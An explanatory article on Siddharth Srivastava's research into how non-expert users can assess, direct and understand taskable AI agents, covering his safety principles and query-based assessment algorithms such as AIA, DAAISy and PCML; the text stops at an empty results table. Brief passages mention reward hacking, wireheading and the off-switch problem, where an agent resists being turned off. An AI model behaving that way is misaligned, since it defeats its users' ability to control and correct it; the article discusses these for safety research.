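# Siddharth Srivastava on AI agents that users can assess, direct and understand

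## Why Srivastava says users must be able to assess their AI agents

Siddharth Srivastava is a computer scientist at Arizona State University, where he directs the Autonomous Agents and Intelligent Robots (AAIR) Lab. He works on automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a machine can choose a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Part of the lab's research is on how a person with no training in AI can find out what a particular robot or software agent can safely do before giving it a job, and find out again after the agent changes. Srivastava says the makers of such agents cannot settle this for users, so users need a way to examine the agents for themselves.

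Srivastava earned his doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where his dissertation won an award. According to the biography in Carnegie Mellon University's *RI Seminar*, he then did postdoctoral research at the University of California, Berkeley, in the group of Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and later became a staff scientist at the United Technologies Research Center in Berkeley. In 2020, by then at Arizona State, he won a National Science Foundation CAREER award, a grant to early-career faculty of about half a million dollars over five years, as Arizona State University's *AI and the science of abstraction* (2020) reported. He is also an affiliate of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's AI safety centre at Berkeley. CHAI's *Our People* and his university profile, Arizona State University's *Siddharth Srivastava*, list him as an associate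 professor. A student newspaper article of February 2026, The State Press' *ASU's AAIR Lab increases autonomous robot reasoning*, calls him "a professor", but newspapers often use that word for any rank, so associate professor is the safer reading.

### Taskable agents and how to describe what they do

Srivastava's argument concerns "taskable" AI systems, which work out and carry out the many steps needed to achieve a result the user chooses. His examples in *Unifying Principles and Metrics for Safe and Assistive AI* (Srivastava, 2021) are household robots that set the table or do the laundry, factory robots that help workers assemble heavy parts, and digital assistants that plan a holiday.

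Such an instruction leaves out most of what the user wants. In Arizona State University's *Dirty, dull or dangerous* (2024), Srivastava gave the example of asking a robot for coffee. "I don't want it to show up with coffee beans", he said, and he also doesn't want it to run into his family or burn the house down while brewing. He told the university in 2020 that robots should "fall back to humans only when necessary", because constant requests for help defeat the purpose. A robot will therefore have to handle some unforeseen situations, such as a cat asleep in the laundry, without checking with its owner. Users who supervise an agent less need to know more about it beforehand, which makes the question of assessment harder to avoid.

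An AI agent is usually a black box to its user, who can observe its behaviour but not its internal workings. It might run a neural network, a search procedure or a mixture of the two. A description of its abilities that depended on those internals would be of little use to the user anyway, so Srivastava wants descriptions in terms the user already understands.

Planning researchers have a standard way to write such descriptions. They start from predicates, which are statements about the world that are true or false in a given state, such as "the player has the key". They then describe each action by its preconditions (what must hold before the action can work) and its effects (what the action changes). The usual notation is the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. Srivastava and Verma, in *User-Driven Capability Assessment of Taskable AI Systems*, a 2025 tutorial that Srivastava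 prepared with his former doctoral student Pulkit Verma, use the example of a game character opening a door. A simplified version runs:

```
(:action open-door
  :parameters (?place)
  :precondition (and (has-key)
                     (at ?place)
                     (next-to-door ?place))
  :effect (door-open))
```

Here `?place` stands for any location. The player can open the door if the player has the key and is at a place next to the door, and afterwards the door is open. In the tutorial's own version, the door opens with probability 0.95, and with probability 0.05 the player loses the key and the game ends. Someone who has never seen the game's code can read this and learn that an attempt has a one in twenty chance of ending the game.

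However, such a description can include only what its predicates can express. If nobody has supplied a predicate for the cat behind the door, the description will leave the cat out.

### Two principles, and the operator who takes the blame

The 2021 paper starts from two bodies of research that had little to do with each other. AI safety researchers ask how to design systems that humans can safely instruct and control, while researchers studying AI and the future of work ask what happens to workers who can't instruct and control them. Srivastava sees these as two sides of one question about how humans would work with AI systems. He also had a practical stake in the future of work, since his lab held a $1 million National Science Foundation grant to adapt robots so that factory workers could keep their jobs as automation spread. He wanted principles anyone could use to compare systems, whatever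 their internal design.

The principle he labels P1, which is close to common sense, is that an AI system must make it easy for its operators to use it safely. "Using" a system here means instructing it to change its behaviour, and the operators are whoever has the right to do that. The operators of a self-driving car could be all its passengers, or only adults who have passed an exam, depending on whose instructions the car takes. P2 requires that the system make it easy for its operators to *learn* how to use it safely.

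Srivastava attaches five dimensions of evaluation to these principles. E1 to E4 belong to P1, and P2 adds E5.

- **E1** is how inclusive the set of operators is. A system that only people with a PhD in AI can run does poorly.
- **E2** is how easily those operators can change its behaviour.
- **E3** is the set of tasks it can be used for.
- **E4** is the form of safety guarantee it offers. The better systems come with stated conditions under which someone can put an upper bound on the expected risk.
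- **E5** is how easy it is to learn to use the system, including the prerequisites, the cost of training, and whether people can train on the job.

A robot vacuum cleaner and an industrial robot both satisfy P1, but in opposite ways. The vacuum cleaner takes almost no skill to use and does one narrow job. It may still tug at an electrical cable on the floor, but the likely damage is small and people have accepted it. The industrial robot is dangerous, so its owners make it safe by keeping people away. Nobody may enter its area while it is running, except to guide it by hand within limits on speed and range. Only skilled engineers change what it does, while the day-to-day operators watch predictable motions and can stop it from a safe spot. The factory allows only operators who will find the robot easy to use safely.

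Srivastava sees a gap in P1 because it doesn't measure the training that turns a person into an operator. If the robot hurts someone, its maker can reply that the person at the controls was "insufficiently trained", and so was not an operator for whom the maker had promised safety. The robot would still comply with P1. Any machine, however dangerous, could comply if its maker defined qualified operators narrowly enough. Srivastava adds that if P1 were sufficient, there would be no need for research on explainable AI, since P1 doesn't require a system to be understandable.

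P2 redefines operators as people qualified to start learning to use the system, so the training they need to become competent counts against the product. Srivastava also wants the deployed system to do the teaching. He suggests borrowing methods from intelligent tutoring software to estimate what a user already knows, then teaching only what is missing and introducing new functions gradually. The US Office of Naval Research has since funded related work. His Arizona State University research portal page lists several grants, including one for adaptive training for adaptive AI systems, which ran from May 2023 to April 2026, and an earlier one for shipboard assistants for troubleshooting AI.

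Srivastava writes that P1 is enough for systems that require very little of their operators, like the vacuum cleaner, and for systems that do not adapt and have only a small set of operators. The industrial robot behind its barrier seems to belong to the second group. P2 is for taskable systems that many non-experts will use for a wide range of jobs. An industrial robot sold to households and used without a barrier would roughly fit that description.

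P2 accomplishes less than it might because its dimensions come without measures. Srivastava gives no units, thresholds or weights, and says that turning the principle into metrics will require further research across several disciplines. This gap matters most where the dimensions conflict. He observes that safety guarantees often weaken as the set of operators grows, but P2 provides no way to decide whether a robot that anyone can command but that has only a loose bound on risk is better or worse than one that has a tight bound but requires a month's course. P2 also doesn't fully close the loophole. A maker could still say that the course was easy and the injured customer failed it, but an outsider could now check that claim, for instance by timing a group of ordinary customers as they learn.

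Srivastava also stretches P2 a little to make it cover so much. Under E5, he counts it against a system if it can wirehead, meaning that it tampers with its own reward signal instead of doing the task, or if it derives the wrong objective from an instruction, because people will struggle to learn how to instruct such a system safely. That is often true, but a system could also be very easy to learn to use and still leave its users confidently mistaken about what it does. A measure of how fast people learn would miss this unless it also tested whether what they had learned was true.

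### What designers can and cannot check in advance

In 2024, Srivastava and Georgios Fainekos, a researcher at Toyota Motor North America, argued in *Safety Beyond Verification* that engineers' existing methods for establishing that a machine is safe are not enough for taskable systems. These methods depend, they argued, on knowledge that nobody has when such a system leaves the factory.

Verification means checking, by proof or by test, that a system has the properties in its specification, while validation means checking whether the specification was the right one. The 2025 tutorial illustrates verification with a model of a car whose velocity must stay between 0 and 20 and must be zero when the car reaches its final location. The engineer marks every state that breaks one of these rules as forbidden, then looks for any possible run of the program that ends in a forbidden state. To do this,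 the engineer needs the program, assumptions about the environment and the safety property.

With a taskable agent, all of these are in doubt. The user will choose the task later, in surroundings the designer has never seen, and will have their own worries about what could go wrong. Even the program is missing in a sense, because the designer ships code that governs how the agent computes its behaviour, such as DQN, an algorithm that learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. The instructions that drive the motors are created only after someone assigns a task. Srivastava and Fainekos stress that this holds even for an agent that never learns after it is sold, because a fixed planning program still produces new behaviour for each new task.

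Their example is a hospital robot. Its designers can and should establish limits on its speed and acceleration. But the people on the ward need to know things such as whether it could deliver critical medication to the wrong room, and whether they can rely on it to bring a life-saving drug in an emergency. The answers depend on that hospital's tasks, layout and priorities.

The repair trade also protects people who use ordinary machines. A driver whose car shudders under braking can stop at the local garage, and the mechanic can probably find the cause, because cars of one model have the same limited set of parts and fail in similar ways. Agents that adapt to their owners become different from one another. An engineer who spent weeks verifying one household's robot for one task would have learned little about the robot next door, so nobody can spread the cost of verification over many customers.

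The argument seems to depend on this last step, which is open to question. A hospital, unlike a lone consumer, could employ engineers to define a correct delivery in its own building and have the robot verified against that definition. Srivastava and Fainekos would answer that repeating this effort for every site is infeasible, which is plausible, but they offer no figures. If automated tools made site-by-site verification easy, the distinction between "verification" and "user-driven assessment" would be much less clear. Some of what they propose looks like such tools. They want methods that generate safety properties with the user's feedback and feed them into the agent's planning, and methods that re-check only what has changed after an update. They point to Tesla's 2021 update of its self-driving software as the sort of event that leaves owners unsure what their machine can still do. Their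 case is much stronger for a household, which has no engineers to call on.

They also accept that designers can use verification to secure physical safety properties that should hold across all tasks and environments, though they call such properties necessary but not sufficient. If designers can state a requirement but cannot prove in advance that the agent will meet it, software may still be able to monitor the requirement while the agent runs. Designers can therefore set general safety limits, but someone else still has to find out whether a particular job within those limits is safe for a particular person.

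### Four gaps between a wish and its result

In the 2025 tutorial, Srivastava and Verma break that remaining problem into four gaps along the path from what a user wants to what finally happens.

A user's specification can omit part of what the user intends, as when someone who wants a hot drink and an intact house says only "bring me coffee". The request then has to become a goal or a utility function, which is a numerical score for outcomes that the agent tries to maximise, and this objective may not match the request. The user also cannot predict how the agent will compute its behaviour from the objective, because the agent has constraints unknown to the user (a robot arm may not reach the top shelf), its code may adapt in ways unknown to the designer, and its plans are mostly not the best available. Finally, the real outcome can differ from the behaviour the agent computed, as when a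 cup slips from a gripper that should have held it.

Several well-known problems in AI safety arise along this path, although the boundaries are not sharp. In reward hacking, the agent earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how someone specified the reward, so the problem lies mainly between specification and objective. The tutorial defines a side effect as an unexpected problem that accompanies a success. Many side effects start between intent and specification, because the user did not think to mention the rug, but others appear only at the end, when the agent follows a plan that looked harmless and knocks over a vase. In the off-switch problem, the agent does not let its user turn it off. This fits best between objective and behaviour, because a planner told only to "fetch the coffee" can still conclude that it must stay switched on to do so. One could also trace the problem further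 back, to an objective that gave no weight to the user's wish to stop the machine.

A user cannot inspect each of these steps, so Srivastava and Verma call for end-to-end assessment from the user's perspective, done in the particular deployment and repeated as things change. Such a test can reveal that something went wrong even if the user doesn't know where. But it may not show what to fix, so the user may not know whether to reword the request or send the robot back.

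In his February 2026 interview with The State Press, Srivastava similarly said that to use AI more productively, people need to reach the point where they can identify what their systems can safely do and then let them do it. He said the methods of assessment have to work "even while the systems are changing". He also said that experiments with real robots often expose assumptions that researchers must deal with before anyone can rely on a system, and that many existing methods stop working altogether when such an assumption no longer holds.

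Srivastava is concerned here with one person using one agent for one job. In the 2021 and 2024 papers, he takes no position on catastrophic risk from AI or on what governments should demand of developers. Srivastava and Fainekos mention regulatory guidelines only as a further source of safety considerations for an assessment to include. In 2021, Srivastava made a fairly modest request of developers. He asked that an agent accept instructions while connected to a simulator, so that an independent program can observe what it does with them and build a readable model of its limits. He pointed out that developers already test their systems in simulators and that a taskable agent has to accept instructions anyway.

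## Learning what an agent can do by asking it questions

*Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) described an early version of such a program, an assessor that runs tests on a black-box agent and turns the results into a list of actions with preconditions and effects. The paper gives the example of a customer who is unsure whether a robot can deliver groceries. The customer could ask a human courier whether it would be all right to carry refrigerated food in an ordinary bag, and in summer a "yes" would be worrying. A robot may be unable to answer that question, but it can carry out a plan in a simulator while the assessor records what happens.

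Each test, or query, consists of a starting state and a plan. The response is the number of steps the agent completed before getting stuck and the state it ended up in. In workshop slides on the same algorithm, Verma and colleagues gave the example of a laboratory robot that starts with empty hands and is given a plan to pick up one beaker and then another. It completes only the first step and ends with both hands holding the first beaker. A user could reasonably suspect from this that the robot needs both hands to pick up one beaker.

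### What the assessor needs

The assessor needs a simulator that works with the agent. The user supplies the predicates but doesn't have to see the queries. Each predicate needs a small program that works out from the simulator's state whether the predicate is true. The agent supplies the names of its actions and the number of objects each one involves, without having to know the user's predicates.

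The simplest version of the problem makes strong assumptions. The outcome of every action is certain, the assessor can see everything relevant, and the agent does not change during the assessment. The agent's actions must also fit a format that planning researchers call STRIPS, in which a precondition is a list of things that must all hold and an effect is a fixed list of changes. An action that opens a door with either a key or a crowbar would not fit, because the precondition list cannot include "or". Later work by the same group relaxes some of these assumptions, including the one that outcomes are certain.

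### Why watching is not enough

The assessor could instead watch the agent at work, and researchers have built many "passive learners" that do this. One simple kind collects the states in which the agent carried out an action and treats whatever they have in common as the action's precondition. Srivastava and Verma point out that if every package the robot has unloaded was brown, the learner may wrongly treat being brown as a precondition for unloading a package.

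Verma and Srivastava (2021) argue in *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* that ignoring predicates no action changes, such as a package's colour, doesn't solve the problem if the agent has an action that paints things. They add that passive learners can also miss real preconditions. If a learner has only seen a truck drive within one city, it can't tell whether the truck can drive between cities.

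An assessor that can run queries can put a green package in front of the robot and have it try the unloading action. Verma and Srivastava connect this to Judea Pearl's theory of causation, which holds that observation alone can establish only associations. A query is an intervention, because the assessor sets both the starting state and the actions. They prove that, under the assumptions above, a model learned this way contains all the real causal relationships and no false ones.

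The simulator must be able to produce a package that isn't brown. Otherwise, no query can separate the model that requires brown packages from the model that ignores colour. The algorithm keeps both models in that case, so the user would at least find out that the question is still open.

Research on passive learning has also continued since 2021. *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* (2024) presents a scalable way to learn such models from action sequences alone, and *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information About Actions and States* (2026) deals with records that contain very little information. Some newer passive learners may therefore not share the weaknesses of older ones. This progress helps a household user less, because someone who watches a robot do the same few chores every day can't ensure that the record is varied enough. A method that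 starts from actions alone must also create its own predicates, which the user may not recognise.

### The Agent Interrogation Algorithm

Verma and colleagues' assessor chooses its queries with the Agent Interrogation Algorithm (AIA). The algorithm starts with an empty model and fills in one slot at a time. A slot is a place where a predicate could appear. For example, "has the key" could appear in the precondition of "open the door".

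1. AIA picks a slot and makes three copies of its current partial model. For a precondition, one copy requires the predicate to be true, another requires it to be false, and the third leaves it out.
2. It takes two of the copies and uses a planner to find a query for which they predict different results.
3. It runs the query on the agent in the simulator.
4. It discards any copy whose prediction the result contradicts, compares the copies that remain, and goes on to the next slot.

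Srivastava and Verma's tutorial works through this with the game character at the door, leaving out the element of chance. There are four predicates: the player has the key, the door is open, a place is next to the door, and the player is at that place. The precondition can require each predicate to be true, require it to be false or leave it out. Likewise, the effect can make it true, make it false or leave it alone. That makes nine combinations for each predicate, and 9 to the power 4, or 6,561, candidate models of a single action. (Some of these are redundant, since an effect that makes something true does nothing if the precondition already required it to be true. The 2021 paper leaves such cases out of its own count, which would reduce the total here to 2,401.)

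Suppose AIA starts with the key in the precondition. Each of its three partial models leaves the other seven slots open, so each covers 3^7, or 2,187, complete models. AIA's first query could be a plan to open the door, starting with the player next to the closed door and holding the key. The partial model that requires the player *not* to have the key predicts failure, while the other two predict success. The agent opens the door, so AIA discards the 2,187 candidates covered by the first model, a third of the total.

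The second query has the same starting state but without the key. The model that leaves the key out predicts success, but the agent fails, so AIA removes another 2,187 candidates and establishes that the key is required.

If the player had been standing across the room, the agent would have failed for a reason that is not in any of the three partial models, and AIA would have learned nothing about the key. AIA therefore discards a model directly only when the agent completes the whole plan. When the agent gets stuck, AIA looks for a state in which the agent can carry out the failed action, then tests the differences between the two states one at a time. In the second query above, the key is the only difference from a state in which the agent succeeded, so the key must be the cause of the failure.

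Discarding candidate models early makes the method practical. With eight predicates instead of four, the number of candidate models for this action would rise from 6,561 to about 43 million, but the number of slots would only double from eight to sixteen. The number of queries grows roughly with the number of slots.

### Finding a query on which two models disagree

AIA finds a useful query by solving a planning problem. It builds an artificial world with two copies of every predicate, one for each of the two models it is comparing. If both models allow an action, the action changes each copy according to the corresponding model. If only one allows it, the action switches on a special marker. The planner's goal is to reach a state in which the two copies differ or the marker is on, and any plan that reaches this goal can be used as the query. Verma and colleagues prove that the planning problem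 has a solution exactly when some query of this kind can tell the two models apart.

In one of their examples, two partial models describe how a robot loads a truck. One requires both the truck and the package to be at the loading place, and the other requires only the truck to be there. If the truck is there but the package isn't, the models give different predictions about whether the robot can load the package, so a one-step plan is enough to tell them apart.

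Verma and Srivastava also considered a richer query in which the agent reports which precondition was missing when it failed. Two queries per action would be enough, one that fails and one that succeeds. But an agent that can't already identify an action's preconditions might have to try the action in every possible state before it could answer. AIA's simpler queries leave most of the work to the assessor, which fits Srivastava's aim of requiring little from developers.

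### What the experiments found

Verma and colleagues tested AIA on ten standard problems, called domains, from the International Planning Competition. In each domain, the agent ran on a model that AIA could not access. The predicate counts below include each way of applying a predicate to an action's objects.

| Domain | Predicates | Actions | Queries | Average time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
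| Gripper | 5 | 3 | 17 | 18.0 ms |
| Blocksworld | 9 | 4 | 48 | 8.4 ms |
| Miconic | 10 | 4 | 39 | 9.2 ms |
| Parking | 18 | 4 | 63 | 16.5 ms |
| Logistics | 18 | 6 | 68 | 24.4 ms |
| Satellite | 17 | 5 | 41 | 11.6 ms |
| Termes | 22 | 7 | 134 | 17.0 ms |
| Rovers | 82 | 9 | 370 | 5.1 ms |
| Barman | 83 | 17 | 357 | 18.5 ms |
| Freecell | 100 | 10 | 535 | 2.24 s |

AIA learned the correct model. Even Gripper, the smallest domain, has about 200 trillion candidate models by the tutorial's way of counting, and AIA needed 17 queries to find the correct one. At these speeds, all the queries for Rovers would take about two seconds, and those for Freecell about 20 minutes.

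The researchers compared AIA with FAMA, a passive learner from 2019. They gave FAMA randomly generated records, each with a starting state, three actions and a final state. FAMA sometimes came close to the correct model sooner than AIA, but its accuracy fluctuated as more records came in, so a user would not have known when to stop. FAMA ran out of memory on Freecell and Barman, and on Logistics it generated an incorrect planning problem.

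The setup of the comparison somewhat favours AIA. Random three-step records match the length of AIA's longest queries, but an observer watching a robot do useful work would probably collect different ones. In their tutorial, Srivastava and Verma use the example of a domain where their assessor needed 134 queries and FAMA ran out of memory at 46 records. The count of 134 matches Termes, which has preconditions that require something to be false. FAMA assumes that no such preconditions exist, so it could not have found the correct model even with more memory.

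Verma and colleagues also tested AIA on two simulated games, Sokoban and Doors, in which the agent reports each state as an image. They wrote an image classifier for every predicate, and AIA again found the correct models, after an average of 201 queries for Sokoban and 252 for Doors. The Doors figure is surprisingly high, because the game's 10 predicates and 2 actions give only 40 slots. The paper doesn't explain why AIA needed about six times as many queries as slots.

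All of these agents, including the two that reported images, had an underlying model in the STRIPS format. The experiments therefore show that AIA can recover such a model when one exists. They don't test how well it works on an agent whose behaviour fits the format badly, as that of many real robots might.

The paper's main theorem guarantees that AIA always finishes and that every model it returns is functionally equivalent to the agent's true model, so no query of this kind could tell them apart. The theorem assumes that the user's predicates can express the true model and that the simulator's responses are right. The user still has to read the model and decide whether the agent is fit for the job.

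### Checking an agent again after an update

A correct model can go out of date. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) describes a planetary rover that can collect a rock sample whenever its battery is at least half charged. After a software update, it can do so only when the battery is full. Mission planners who don't know about the change would struggle to collect enough samples, and several missions might be at risk.

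The planners could run AIA again from the beginning. To reduce the work, Nayyar and her co-authors designed DAAISy (Differential Assessment of AI Systems), which reuses the old model. It uses a small record of what the updated agent has done to identify which slots may have changed, then runs queries only about those.

New abilities are the easier change to find, because they can show up directly in the record. If the rover samples a rock on reserve power, the old precondition must be wrong. DAAISy checks the states before and after each recorded action against the old model, and marks a slot as suspect when its old value is inconsistent with those states.

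Lost abilities leave no such evidence, since an agent that can no longer do something doesn't do it. Srivastava and Verma use the example of a robot that carries samples from a laboratory to a warehouse. According to the old model, the robot can go there directly. After the update, it goes by way of a factory. If the robot always takes the shortest route available, the detour means the direct route no longer works.

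DAAISy applies this reasoning to any pair of states in the record. It uses the old model to plan the shortest way from one to the other. If that plan is shorter than what the agent did, DAAISy finds the first step at which the two sequences differ. The plan's action at that step either is no longer possible or no longer has the same effect. DAAISy marks every slot of that action as suspect and uses queries to find out what has changed.

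The inference works only if the agent plans optimally, that is, uses as few steps as possible. An agent that accepts any plan that works might go through the factory needlessly, so its detour would prove nothing. The researchers therefore assume that someone can switch the agent into an "optimal planning mode". This is a strong assumption, especially since Srivastava and Verma themselves describe the behaviour of taskable agents as mostly suboptimal. An agent controlled by a neural network may have no such mode. Even when the agent plans optimally, a loss can go undetected if there is another route of the same length.

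In the experiments, Nayyar and her co-authors used six competition domains as the updated agents and made "old" models by changing slots at random. DAAISy received a single record of ten actions generated by an optimal planner. The table gives the average number of queries when half of the slots had changed. For AIA, this is the number it needed to reach the same accuracy as DAAISy.

| Domain | Slots | DAAISy | AIA from scratch | DAAISy as a share of AIA |
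|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 20 | 6.5 | 15.0 | 43% |
| Miconic | 36 | 7.7 | 32.0 | 24% |
| Satellite | 50 | 9.0 | 34.0 | 26% |
| Blocksworld | 52 | 11.4 | 40.0 | 29% |
| Termes | 134 | 27.0 | 115.0 | 23% |
| Rovers | 402 | 61.0 | 316.0 | 19% |

DAAISy needed less than half as many queries in Gripper and about a fifth as many in Rovers, but its models were often incomplete. They were nearly accurate in Gripper and Blocksworld when up to 40% of the slots had changed. With more than half changed, accuracy was at least 70% in five of the six domains, and with every slot changed, it was at least 50% in all six.

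The errors arise because DAAISy examines a slot only if something in the record conflicts with the old model. If the update broke an ability that the agent did not use in those ten actions, the old description stays in place. The theorem for DAAISy is therefore weaker than the one for AIA. It guarantees that the new model is consistent with the record and all the query responses, but the model can still be wrong about things that neither covered. Nayyar and her co-authors note that some finite set of observations would make the model fully correct, but a user has no obvious way to know whether they have collected it.

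The paper leaves open how much an agent must change before starting again from scratch is the better choice. For a dangerous job, starting again looks better whenever queries run quickly. In the 2021 experiments, a complete interrogation of the Rovers agent took only seconds, so avoiding 80% of the queries would save the user very little time. The saving matters more if each query has to run in a slow, detailed physics simulator.

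### How the predicates or the simulator can mislead

Both algorithms depend on the predicates they receive. Suppose a robot can't lift packages heavier than ten kilograms, and the user has supplied no predicate for weight. Two situations that look identical to the assessor will have different results, and AIA may attribute the failure to something it has a predicate for, such as the package's location. Running the query again might expose the problem, but the 2021 implementation stores each response and reuses it if the same query comes up. DAAISy also assumes that the same predicates are adequate before and after an update. An update that made the robot depend on good lighting could go unnoticed if no predicate described the light.

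Errors in the simulator are harder for the user to detect. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the learned model is correct "as per the simulations", and suggest formally verifying simulators. Verification could find programming mistakes, but it wouldn't show that the simulated kitchen resembles the user's own. If cups never slip from the gripper in the simulator, then in the learned model, the robot will always end up holding the cup.

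Reassessment is also difficult when a robot is physically damaged. Nayyar and her co-authors list failing sensors and motors among the reasons an agent's behaviour may change. A record of the real robot's behaviour could reveal such damage, for instance by showing that it avoids a task its worn gripper can no longer manage. But DAAISy then runs its queries in the simulator, where the gripper will still work perfectly unless someone has updated the simulator too.

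## Assessing agents whose abilities are unknown or whose results vary

AIA and DAAISy both start from a list of the agent's actions and assume that an action always has the same result. These assumptions don't fit household robots well. The actions on the list may be too small to mean anything to a user, and even a good robot sometimes drops a cup.

*Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2022) illustrates the first problem with a game based on *The Legend of Zelda*. The hero, Link, must defeat a monster called Ganon, pick up a key and escape through a door. The agent's actions are keystrokes. Knowing exactly what the W key does, which is to turn Link to face up or move him up one cell, doesn't tell a user whether this agent can beat the monster. That depends on how well the agent plans, which an update could change while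 the keys stayed the same. The user needs a list of capabilities, meaning results that the agent can bring about through its own planning.

### Discovering capabilities from changes of state

Verma and colleagues' algorithm, iCaML, gives the agent random tasks and records every state the agent passes through. It then rewrites these states in the user's predicates. Many screens share one description, so the record shrinks to the changes that the user's predicates can express. Each change becomes a candidate capability. In one, Ganon is alive in the cell next to Link before the change and no longer alive after it. iCaML replaces the named objects with variables and merges candidates that have the same form.

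A candidate based on a few examples may lack some of its conditions, so iCaML fills them in with queries, chosen the same way as in AIA. Because the agent has no "defeat the monster" command, iCaML gives it two states, one with Ganon next to Link and one without Ganon, and checks whether the agent can get from the first to the second by its own methods. In the finished description, a player in a cell next to a living monster can reach a state in which the monster is defeated and its cell is empty.

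iCaML still assumes that outcomes are certain and that the assessor can see everything relevant. It also assumes that the agent can move freely between detailed states that share a description. The Zelda predicates leave out which way Link is facing, for example, although he has to face Ganon to attack. This does no harm because Link can always turn around. A robot that got wedged in a narrow corridor would break the assumption.

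To find out whether people understand capabilities better than keystrokes, the researchers recruited 108 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They assigned half to read descriptions of the keystrokes and half to read descriptions of six capabilities that iCaML had learned. Everyone then answered the same five questions. For each one, they looked at two pictures of the game and chose which of several sequences would lead from one to the other.

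After removing participants who failed a check question, the researchers analysed 41 people in the keystroke group and 43 in the capability group. (They report discarding 23 responses, which would leave 85 people, not 84.) The capability group answered all five questions faster, and the differences were statistically significant. It also got more answers right, but the paper gives no significance test for accuracy. The capability group also picked a short summary for each description. Everyone chose correctly for four of the six capabilities, but 16% took "pick key" to mean "break key".

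Some of the time saved may be reading time, since an answer written as keystrokes could run to a dozen steps. The study supports describing an agent by its capabilities instead of its keystrokes, but it didn't test whether people who read such descriptions make safer decisions about which jobs to give an agent.

### Estimating chances from repeated runs

Verma, Karia and Srivastava (2023), in *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings*, presented QACE (Query-based Autonomous Capability Estimation), an algorithm for assessing agents whose capabilities can each have several outcomes, depending on chance. QACE needs the names of those capabilities. In their example, a café robot can pick up an item only if it has a free arm and a charged battery and is where the item is. It then has a 70% chance of ending up with the item, a 20% chance of losing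 its charge and a 10% chance of changing nothing.

A fixed plan is a poor test for this robot, because if it fails to pick up a can, the next step of putting the can in the dishwasher is pointless. QACE's queries are therefore policies, which specify what to do in each possible situation. For example, a policy can tell the robot to pick up an item from the table if its arm is empty, and to go to the dishwasher if it is holding an item elsewhere. QACE runs each policy several times (five in the experiments).

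QACE first works out which outcomes are possible, ignoring how likely they are. Probabilities can take infinitely many values, so leaving them out reduces the problem to the same three options per slot that AIA considers. A planner designed for uncertain outcomes finds a policy that leads to a disagreement between two candidate models, and the robot's behaviour rules out at least one of them. QACE then estimates the probability of each possible outcome by counting how often it occurred. If the robot tried to pick up an item 50 times and succeeded 36 times, the estimated chance of success is 72%.

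Verma and colleagues prove that these estimates become exact as the number of runs grows without limit, provided that the user's predicates can express the true model and there is some state from which the outcomes can be told apart. After a limited number of runs, the estimates are still rough. For example, by the paper's formula, the café robot would try each capability at least 50 times. With 50 tries, an estimate of a true 10% chance would typically be off by about four percentage points, and an outcome with a 1% chance would have a 60% chance of never appearing. These estimates would be accurate enough for a robot handling cans of soda, but not for one handling boiling soup.

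The researchers compared QACE with GLIB, a 2021 method that picks goals far from the starting state and learns from the agent's attempts to reach them. They trained both on one small problem and tested them on problems with twice as many objects. QACE learned faster for a driving agent, a first-responder robot and an elevator controller, while GLIB did slightly better for a warehouse robot. One version of GLIB levelled off at an accuracy that QACE reached with at most 4% as many samples. That version often got stuck because it kept following the same plan after learning something false. The other version ran out of time on the complex agents.

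The paper attributes the exception to the warehouse robot's having only two capabilities, but the appendix lists four capabilities for it. The four agents came from standard planning problems, which suit QACE's notation. The café robot was a harder test because it planned its movements in a three-dimensional simulator. QACE also learned an accurate model of that robot, but GLIB could not run on it.

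### Learning abilities and chances together

*Learning AI-System Capabilities under Stochasticity* (Verma, Karia and colleagues, 2023), a workshop paper, began work on discovering capabilities whose outcomes depend on chance. *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) extended this to agents that run on language models and vision-language models, which also take images as input. Such agents may fail in only some situations, for reasons nobody programmed, so the paper's method, Probabilistic Capability Model Learning (PCML), lets the probability of each outcome depend on the situation. PCML also allows conditions that contain "or", which AIA could not express.

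The paper's example is a vacuum robot with three possible outcomes, whose probabilities are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. Suppose these outcomes are a clean room, a flat battery and a robot stuck under the sofa. PCML would learn about the robot as follows.

1. It starts with random behaviour in the simulator and records which predicates change. Each change becomes an "intent", a result that PCML can ask the agent to achieve. If one room became clean, PCML adds the intent of cleaning each of the other rooms.
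2. For each capability, it groups the states in which the agent has tried it according to the effects that followed.
3. It builds two models from these groups. The pessimistic model includes only what PCML has observed, while the optimistic model includes everything that the observations haven't ruled out. If the robot has only ever cleaned with the lights on, the pessimistic model predicts that nothing will happen in the dark. The optimistic model can predict the usual three outcomes there.
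4. It searches for a policy on which the two models disagree, such as turning off the lights and asking for a clean room, and has the agent carry it out 25 times.
5. It adds the results to its data, looks for new capabilities, rebuilds both models and repeats the process.

If the robot works equally well in the dark, the pessimistic model expands to include dark rooms. If it never moves there, the optimistic model shrinks to exclude them. The chance of never seeing a given outcome of probability 0.25 in 25 runs is less than one in a thousand.

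PCML chooses a test by calculating how likely each state would be under each model after a sequence of capabilities. One version, PCML-E, measures the models' disagreement by total variation distance, which is half the sum of |p(s) − q(s)| over all states s, where p and q are the probabilities under the two models. The distance is 0 if the models agree completely and 1 if they have no possible outcome in common. In the dark room, one model gives "no change" a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0, so the distance is 1 and the test is as informative as possible.

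There are usually too many sequences to check them all, so PCML uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs. At each step, the search picks the capability c with the highest value of

Q(s,c) + κ√(ln N(s) / N(s,c))

Here Q(s,c) is the expected disagreement after choosing c in state s, N(s) is how often the search has visited s, and N(s,c) is how often it has chosen c there. The second term favours capabilities that the search has chosen less often, and the constant κ sets how strongly. The other version, PCML-S, reduces computation by following sampled states instead of whole distributions. It rewards reaching any state that only one of the models allows, since observing that state would immediately rule out the other model.

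### What PCML found

Bramblett and colleagues compared PCML with random testing, which used the same learning method but chose sequences of 30 capabilities at random. They measured each learned model's error as the difference between its outcome frequencies and those in a separate set of the agent's runs.

| Environment | Agent | Result for PCML |
|---|---|---|
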